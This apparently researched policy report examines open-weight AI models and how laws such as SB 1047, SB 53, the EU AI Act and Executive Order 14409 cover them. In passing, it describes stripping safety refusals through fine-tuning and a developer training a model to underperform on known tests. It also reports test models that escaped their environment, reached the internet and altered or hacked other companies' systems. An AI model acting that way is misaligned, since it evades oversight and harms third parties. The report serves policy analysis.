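# Open-weight AI models and the case for and against legal limits on releasing them

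## What an open-weight release is and why it is disputed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their best models on private servers, and people use these closed models through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should restrict open-weight releases once a model is capable enough to help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Hardly anyone disputes the underlying fact that a developer cannot take published weights back.

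### What the weights are and what a holder can do with them

A large language model is essentially a large collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers using vast amounts of text until the model can predict and then generate language. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that much of what the model has learned ends up in those numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who downloads the finished file gets the result without paying for the training.

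Anyone with the file can run the model, study its inner workings, train it further and pass copies on. A hospital, for instance, could run it on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that users pay only for computing and get a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

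Downloading a model is easier than running it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary personal computer. Most people who use the largest open-weight models will therefore go through a host, a company that stores the weights for download or runs the model for customers. Hosting by other companies helps a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, says publishing the weights addresses this by letting the model run on machines that other companies have already bought.

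A closed developer keeps controls over its models that an open one gives up. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. A closed developer can also fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. AISI concludes that, for a model with dangerous capabilities, open release creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also lists this permanence among the benefits of open release, because no provider can retire a model that others have built on.

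Closed models are not safe either. Thieves can steal their weights, and users can trick them into giving harmful answers. But the developer of a closed model can still do more afterwards than the developer of an open-weight one.

### Changing a model and guarding it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts or code. Anyone with the weights can do this without asking the developer, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

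Developers use further training to make a model decline harmful requests. These refusals are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them, but the same kind of training can remove them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reported in March 2026 that the download site Hugging Face already held thousands of versions of advanced models from which people had deliberately removed the refusals. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for a Brussels think tank, cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

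Other safeguards sit outside the weights, with whoever operates the model: filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, bans on abusive users. A host that runs an open-weight model for customers can apply all of them. A person with a private copy can leave them out, and no one else is in a position to notice. (Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and that too can remove safety features, but there the developer at least holds the training data and the off switch.)

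Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but outsiders can also distill a closed model without access to its weights, by sending it requests in bulk and collecting the answers. Keeping weights private therefore does not entirely keep a model's abilities private, and some of them may appear in another company's open release.

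### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", which overstates what they have received. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. For AI, Lambert, a researcher who has helped build such systems, reserves it in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the work. SmolLM, Marin and OLMo, which comes from the research institute Ai2, meet that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models meet it only in part, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Most well-known releases fall far short of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable releases it examined supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

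Without the training data, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or fully check where it came from, which is a serious loss for science. Withholding the data does little to prevent misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. The legal argument therefore centres on weights.

Releases also come with licences. Some, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, permit nearly everything. Others add conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once revenue exceeds $20 million, and Meta's Llama licence forbids certain uses. But a licence is a contract and cannot physically prevent anyone from breaking its terms. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

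### The steps between closed and open

AI models can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six steps, which later writers have widely adopted. The table follows these steps, with recent models in the last two rows.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
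| Staged release | Larger versions at intervals, while the developer studies misuse | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Hosted access | A page or app for typing requests and seeing results | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API access | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, without all of the training data and code | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
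| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Ai2's Olmo 3 |

When models move along this scale, they nearly always become more open. GPT-2 has long been downloadable. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked twelve days after the first stage. A developer can "gate" a download by giving the weights only to approved people, but Solaiman warns that this is unreliable because recipients can pass copies on.

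*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, which is right for a developer choosing how to release a model. For a legislator, the boundary between API access and downloadable weights matters much more than the others, because it is the point after which the developer can no longer reverse the release.

### Who publishes weights and who does not

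Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese companies, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed in July 2026. This was still true at the start of December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models, with 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and a closed model had reached Kimi's level about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, scored highest among American open-weight models, with 323.

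Amazon (2026) also compared Ergo with models from other publishers, including China's Z.ai (GLM-5.3), France's Mistral (Mistral Large 4) and, in the United States, Meta (Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra) and Thinking Machines (Inkling 2 Small). OpenAI and Google release open-weight model families, gpt-oss and Gemma, but keep stronger models closed. Anthropic had released no open-weight model by late July 2026, as Masnick (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

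### How the dispute grew

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them where anyone could download them. Meta later made newer versions generally available. Many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

The dispute reached legislation in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Supporters of open models feared the bill would hold developers responsible for copies they no longer controlled. The governor vetoed it that September.

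In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls that observers began to predict that Beijing would force its companies to close their models, but the companies kept releasing open ones.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model that ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Within days, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction the laboratories behind them. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The dispute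 continued late that month, when Anthropic called the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk in a report.

### The range of positions

Those at one end of the dispute want no special limits on open weights. Their fullest recent statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 organised by Nvidia. More than two hundred companies and other bodies signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and OpenAI and Google joined a few days later. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outsiders find more flaws than one company does. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. They base their claim about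 safety on the record of open-source software, and the letter contains no measurements of AI models to support it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered three days later in a company statement. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, above all in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to deploy. This is a forecast too, and Amodei says testing should settle the question. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips for running both open and closed models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

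A testing rule must also specify what happens when a model fails, which Amodei's statement does not do. Conditional limits address this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release of an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, and would not restrict less capable models. In 2023, Seger and colleagues had already advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models. China may be moving toward similar limits. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging scheme in which basic models can be released freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models stay in the country. Webster, writing the same month, thought that Beijing had not yet decided. In October, Beijing proposed export controls that would cover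 some AI models deployed abroad but exempt API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal fits Cheung and Wang's reading better than Webster's.

The strictest proposed limit is a ban, which can mean two different measures. One would bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, regardless of what those models can do. Amodei objects that the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so such a ban would mostly shield US developers from competition. The other would forbid any model, from any country, that had failed a safety review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports this second ban, arguing that a mandatory review is ineffective if a developer may publish a model that failed it. Opponents usually reply that copies spread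 around the world within minutes, so only people who obey the law would go without the model. This objection is strong against a ban on weights already in circulation, but much weaker against a rule that takes effect before publication, when one company holds the only copy.

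## How laws decide which models they cover

The duties in a law on advanced AI apply only to covered models, meaning those that meet the law's test. Each law has its own name for the category, such as "frontier model" in California and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the European Union. Legislators want to cover only the few systems that could contribute to a disaster. Because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is just by inspecting its weights, they have relied on four kinds of test: the computing used in training, the cost of that computing, the developer's revenue, and the model's measured capability.

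### The figures in the legal texts

The most common test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A law sets a threshold and covers models that exceed it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the figure of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) into American policy. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order's underlying category, the "dual-use foundation model", covered models that had at least tens of billions of weights and performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping to design biological weapons.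 Models that met this definition were still covered if they had safeguards.

The order also singled out open-weight models in this category, which it described as having "widely available" weights. It told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on these models, but did not restrict their release. In July 2024, NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not yet restrict the models. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

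California's legislature borrowed the compute figure, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out, and added a cost test. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. As chip prices fell, larger and larger training runs would therefore have fallen outside the law.

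The law California did enact, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has no cost test. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Frontier developers whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test. As amended, it has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law.

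The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. Commission guidelines treat training that took more than 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

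| Measure | Status | Training compute | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | Size and dangerous ability, in the underlying definition |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | Designation by the Commission |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Over 10^26 FLOP | Training cost over $100 million |
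| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for large developers |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for large developers |
| Executive Order 14409 (US, 2026) | In force, voluntary | None | Classified test of cyber capability |

The compute, cost and revenue thresholds are the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, which fits an open-weight release. Where laws treat open models differently, as parts of the EU Act do, they impose different duties rather than set different thresholds.

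### Two open-weight models against the lines

Researchers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Running the token through the model takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

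Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has more weights, 671 billion, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 37 billion weights are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

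6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25, while DeepSeek-V3's is only a third of it. Both are far above 10^23 but below the American threshold of 10^26, with Llama at 38% of it and DeepSeek-V3 at about 3%. With 37 billion active weights, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed some 450 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion weights in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

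SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have excluded DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Meta reported nearly 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama, which comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4. Llama could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which cloud price a developer considers average, though the compute condition would have excluded it anyway.

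### A threshold that the public cannot see

The federal government now uses a capability test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model" without setting a numerical threshold. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify. The test does not consider biological capability, which the 2023 order had included.

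The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which might include operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that the partners can use the model to strengthen their defences. Under the order, none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release.

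Secrecy makes more sense for the test questions than for the rules about who is covered. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the NSA worries about. Because the process is classified, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect that they will have to engage with the government. With a compute threshold, a company's own engineers could calculate whether its model was covered. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

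Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government imposed export controls that same June on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Companies have reason to consider this when officials invite them to submit a model.

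### The framework's exclusion of open models

On 4 August 2026, the White House showed the finished framework to selected companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, at a closed meeting. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meeting, reported that the document defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This definition excludes open models, and the document also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. By these accounts, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

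Officials added the exclusion of open-weight models when they wrote the framework. The executive order's definition depends on cyber capability alone, so officials could presumably remove the exclusion without a new order. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones.

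Whether it did so is not publicly known. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The last known position is therefore the exclusion reported in August, based on accounts from people who were briefed.

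The White House gave no reason for exempting open-weight models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would make reviewing them rather pointless, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The incentive for American developers is a real consideration. The point about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because the order's benchmark measures a model's ability in cyber operations, which remains when someone removes its refusals. A hospital or bank would also benefit at least as much from thirty days' warning before an open release, which is irreversible, as before a closed one.

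The line also separates very similar products. Tech Policy Press compares two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was closed, and during a cybersecurity test it reached the internet because of a testing company's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and that plan alone would have put the newer model outside the framework, whatever its score on the NSA's benchmark.

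The exclusion changes less for Chinese models, because Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, would have had little reason to join a voluntary framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said such a framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

### Models that the tests misjudge

Compute thresholds can miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 comparatively little further training, so a system close to the best in the world stayed below both the European and the American compute thresholds. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but any threshold low enough to catch V3 would also catch many models that nobody worries about. Far smaller models now outperform Llama 3.1 405B, yet it also remains above the EU's threshold because its training compute never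 changes. A cost test has the same weakness as a compute test and adds the uncertainty about prices. A capability test does better with both V3 and Llama, provided it measures the right danger; the NSA's benchmark, for example, would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

Distillation creates a larger gap, because a small model may inherit valuable abilities from a much larger one while the compute formula counts only the small model's own training. California's total likewise covers the computing a developer uses for its own model and for modifying an earlier one, and its wording does not mention the computing used for a separate "teacher" model. The EU Act's preamble also counts the generation of synthetic data, which would include producing the teacher's answers, but it does not mention the far larger amount of computing used to train the teacher. The bill New York's legislature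 passed in June 2025 tried to address distillation directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule requires someone to prove where the training data came from, and a developer that had copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to volunteer the evidence. A capability test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model acquired its abilities.

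In California and New York, a company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million is still a frontier developer, though it has lighter duties than larger ones. This is a defensible way to spare start-ups paperwork, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do in the wrong hands. It is a particularly poor guide for open-weight models, because other companies can host them and collect the fees, so a developer could have millions of users and modest sales. Conversely, a small team inside Amazon or Meta counts as large because of its parent's revenue. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

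Capability tests formally treat small firms the same as large ones, but a small firm may struggle to find out whether the rules cover it. Stan reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview. The preview did include Meta and Nvidia, the big publishers of open weights. A start-up planning a strong closed model would have to ask the government whether it qualified, without having seen the definition. Compute thresholds are more practical in this respect because a company can forecast its compute before spending anything on training, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. Even then, the result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try and, with open weights, on whether they also test what the model can do after fine-tuning. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, discussing a House bill on incident reporting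 that uses a capability threshold, calls the approach ["tricky but in theory great"](S21).

When a developer does not disclose how much compute it used to train an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the model can still count its weights and see how many are active for each token. This gives one of the two numbers needed for a simple estimate. The file does not show the other, the number of training tokens, or the compute spent on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which the simple formula also leaves out. Outsiders can sometimes show that a model is below the compute threshold, as with DeepSeek-V3, which would have needed 450 trillion training tokens to reach it, but they have to rely on the developer's word when a model is close to the threshold. Training cost is even harder to check because it depends on the same undisclosed quantities and on the price of compute. Revenue is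 easier to verify for a listed company than for a private one.

Measured capability is the only criterion for coverage that outsiders can check for a downloadable model without the developer's help. The NSA could run its benchmark on any Chinese model the day the developer releases the weights, but by then the result could no longer inform the decision to release them. In its first annual review of the definitions in SB 53, due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. It must also seek the views of the open-source community.

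## What California and New York law asks of open-weight developers

If a law covers a model, an open-weight developer's ability to comply depends mostly on when each duty applies. Before release, a law may require the developer to test the model and publish a safety plan. At release, it may require a report, or forbid publication if the risk is unreasonable. After release, it may require the developer to monitor the model, report incidents or shut the model down.

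An open-weight developer can test and document its model before release as well as any developer that keeps its weights private. It can also comply with a ban on unreasonably risky releases, although that may mean never releasing the model. Duties that apply after release are harder to meet, because the developer cannot monitor or recall other people's copies.

### What SB 1047 would have required

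California's SB 1047 never became law, but it would have imposed duties at every one of these points. The version that both houses passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), based those duties on "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

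Harm counted only if a model caused or "materially enabled" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if it was unconnected with the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. Because that list includes release, a developer could have been held responsible for publishing weights that a stranger then used in an attack.

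Before starting to train a covered model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

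An open-weight developer could do all of this, but the testing would be harder. The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools and removing its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private decides which of these changes its customers can make, while one that plans to publish them must consider what any competent stranger might do to them. There is no obvious point at which it has tested enough.

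Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harmful actions to the model. Tracing is difficult with open weights because whoever runs a private copy decides whether to keep logs.

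Under the strictest clause, a developer could not make a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. This would have been much harder for open developers of dangerous models to satisfy, though it did not ban open weights. Suppose tests showed that a model could plan an attack on a power grid once someone had removed its refusals. A closed developer could have argued that filters and account bans made the remaining risk reasonable, but an open developer could have relied only on safeguards inside the weights, and might have had to keep the model private or retrain it without the dangerous ability.

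A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

After release, the developer had to complete a yearly review, hire an outside firm for a yearly audit and have a senior executive sign a yearly compliance statement. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. An open developer could meet these requirements but would have had more trouble bringing them to an end, because it had to keep its protocol and test records for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. A closed developer can start the five-year period by retiring the model.

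The attorney general could have asked a court to block a violation, presumably including a planned release. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. For later violations, the limit rose to 30%. The developer could also have owed damages. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users, so a disclaimer in an open-weight licence would not have protected the developer.

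### How the amendments narrowed the shutdown duty

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, it defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives, without limiting this to copies the developer held. No open-weight developer could have shut down a model this way. The final text defines a full shutdown as stopping training, "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives that the developer controls. The bill counts an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies that other people have downloaded fall outside the duty.

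The amendment made the duty possible to meet but nearly useless against a dangerous open-weight model, because the developer could comply by switching off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. A separate clause might have allowed a few of those copies to be shut down. It required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. Someone running the model on a few rented machines would have used far less than that.

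The final bill likewise limited incident reports to the covered model and derivatives the developer controlled. In August the legislature also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the duty to take reasonable care. This mattered to open developers because they can take care over a release but can hardly give assurances about what strangers will do. The bill would also have given a member of the open-source community one of the nine seats on its new supervisory board.

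The release ban and the duty to add safeguards still applied to derivatives outside the developer's control. (Read literally, the definition of a derivative omits copies that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which looks like a drafting slip. The testing clauses applied to every kind of modification, so they would still have covered those copies.) After the amendments, the bill could do little about weights already in circulation, and it would have affected open models mainly through the developer's decision to publish them.

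### The objections and the veto

Many open-source developers were not reassured. *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products* (Miller, 2024) reported complaints that the bill put unreasonable liability on developers who do not seek a profit and cannot control how others use their technology. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company Andrew Ng founded, called the bill an attack on open source and said its requirements were unclear. In *Fortune* that August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that someone might delete.

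Li's worry does not fit the final definition of a shutdown, which excluded downloaded copies. The complaint about liability is stronger, because the release ban did cover what others might do with a model. But the ban applied only to catastrophic harm from models that had cost more than $100 million to train, which few non-profit developers could afford. As for clarity, courts apply a standard of reasonable care to many products, but none had applied it to published weights, so an open developer would have had to guess what a judge would accept.

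New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* raised the broader concern that if sharing a model brings legal risk, companies will share less and development will concentrate in a few institutions. This could happen even if no developer lost a case, because lawyers at cautious companies would advise them to keep their models closed.

Wiener replied that the bill was a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, similarly described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it. His description is fair to the protocol but leaves out the release ban, which open-weight developers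 had most reason to fear.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning open source. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats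 might appear quickly.

Open-source developers got the outcome they wanted, but the reasons for it only partly help them. The point about small models supports covering more developers, including open ones. Acting on the point about settings would move duties from the company that trains a model to whoever uses it. This would suit open developers, who do not know who is using their weights or for what, but such a law would leave the decision to publish largely unexamined.

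### SB 53 requires disclosure

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 its stricter predecessor. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals for a kill switch and outside audits were dropped.

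The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and how they consider it when deciding whether to release a model. It does not ban risky releases. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, but only "unreleased" ones, so publishing weights does not breach this part of the law.

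A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. An open-weight developer can put all this in the model card, the document that usually accompanies a download.

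Reporting incidents is harder. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Someone who downloads a model under a permissive licence already has permission to modify it, so even a deadly modification might not count under that heading. Harm from a catastrophic risk does count, whoever was running the model. But the deadline runs from discovery and the law does not require developers to look for misuse, so an open developer can comply while knowing very little about how its model is misused.

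SB 53 does not let the state stop a release, but it can hold a developer to its own limits. A company breaks the law if its framework rules out publishing weights above some level of danger and it publishes them anyway. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large". The company could instead change the framework before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty clause gives companies some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to word them vaguely. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties too, but the clause applies only to large developers.

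The law's definition of an incident is also narrow for closed models. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that this triggered no duty to disclose. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Open-weight developers could meet such a duty as easily as other developers, because they would not yet have released the weights.

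### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

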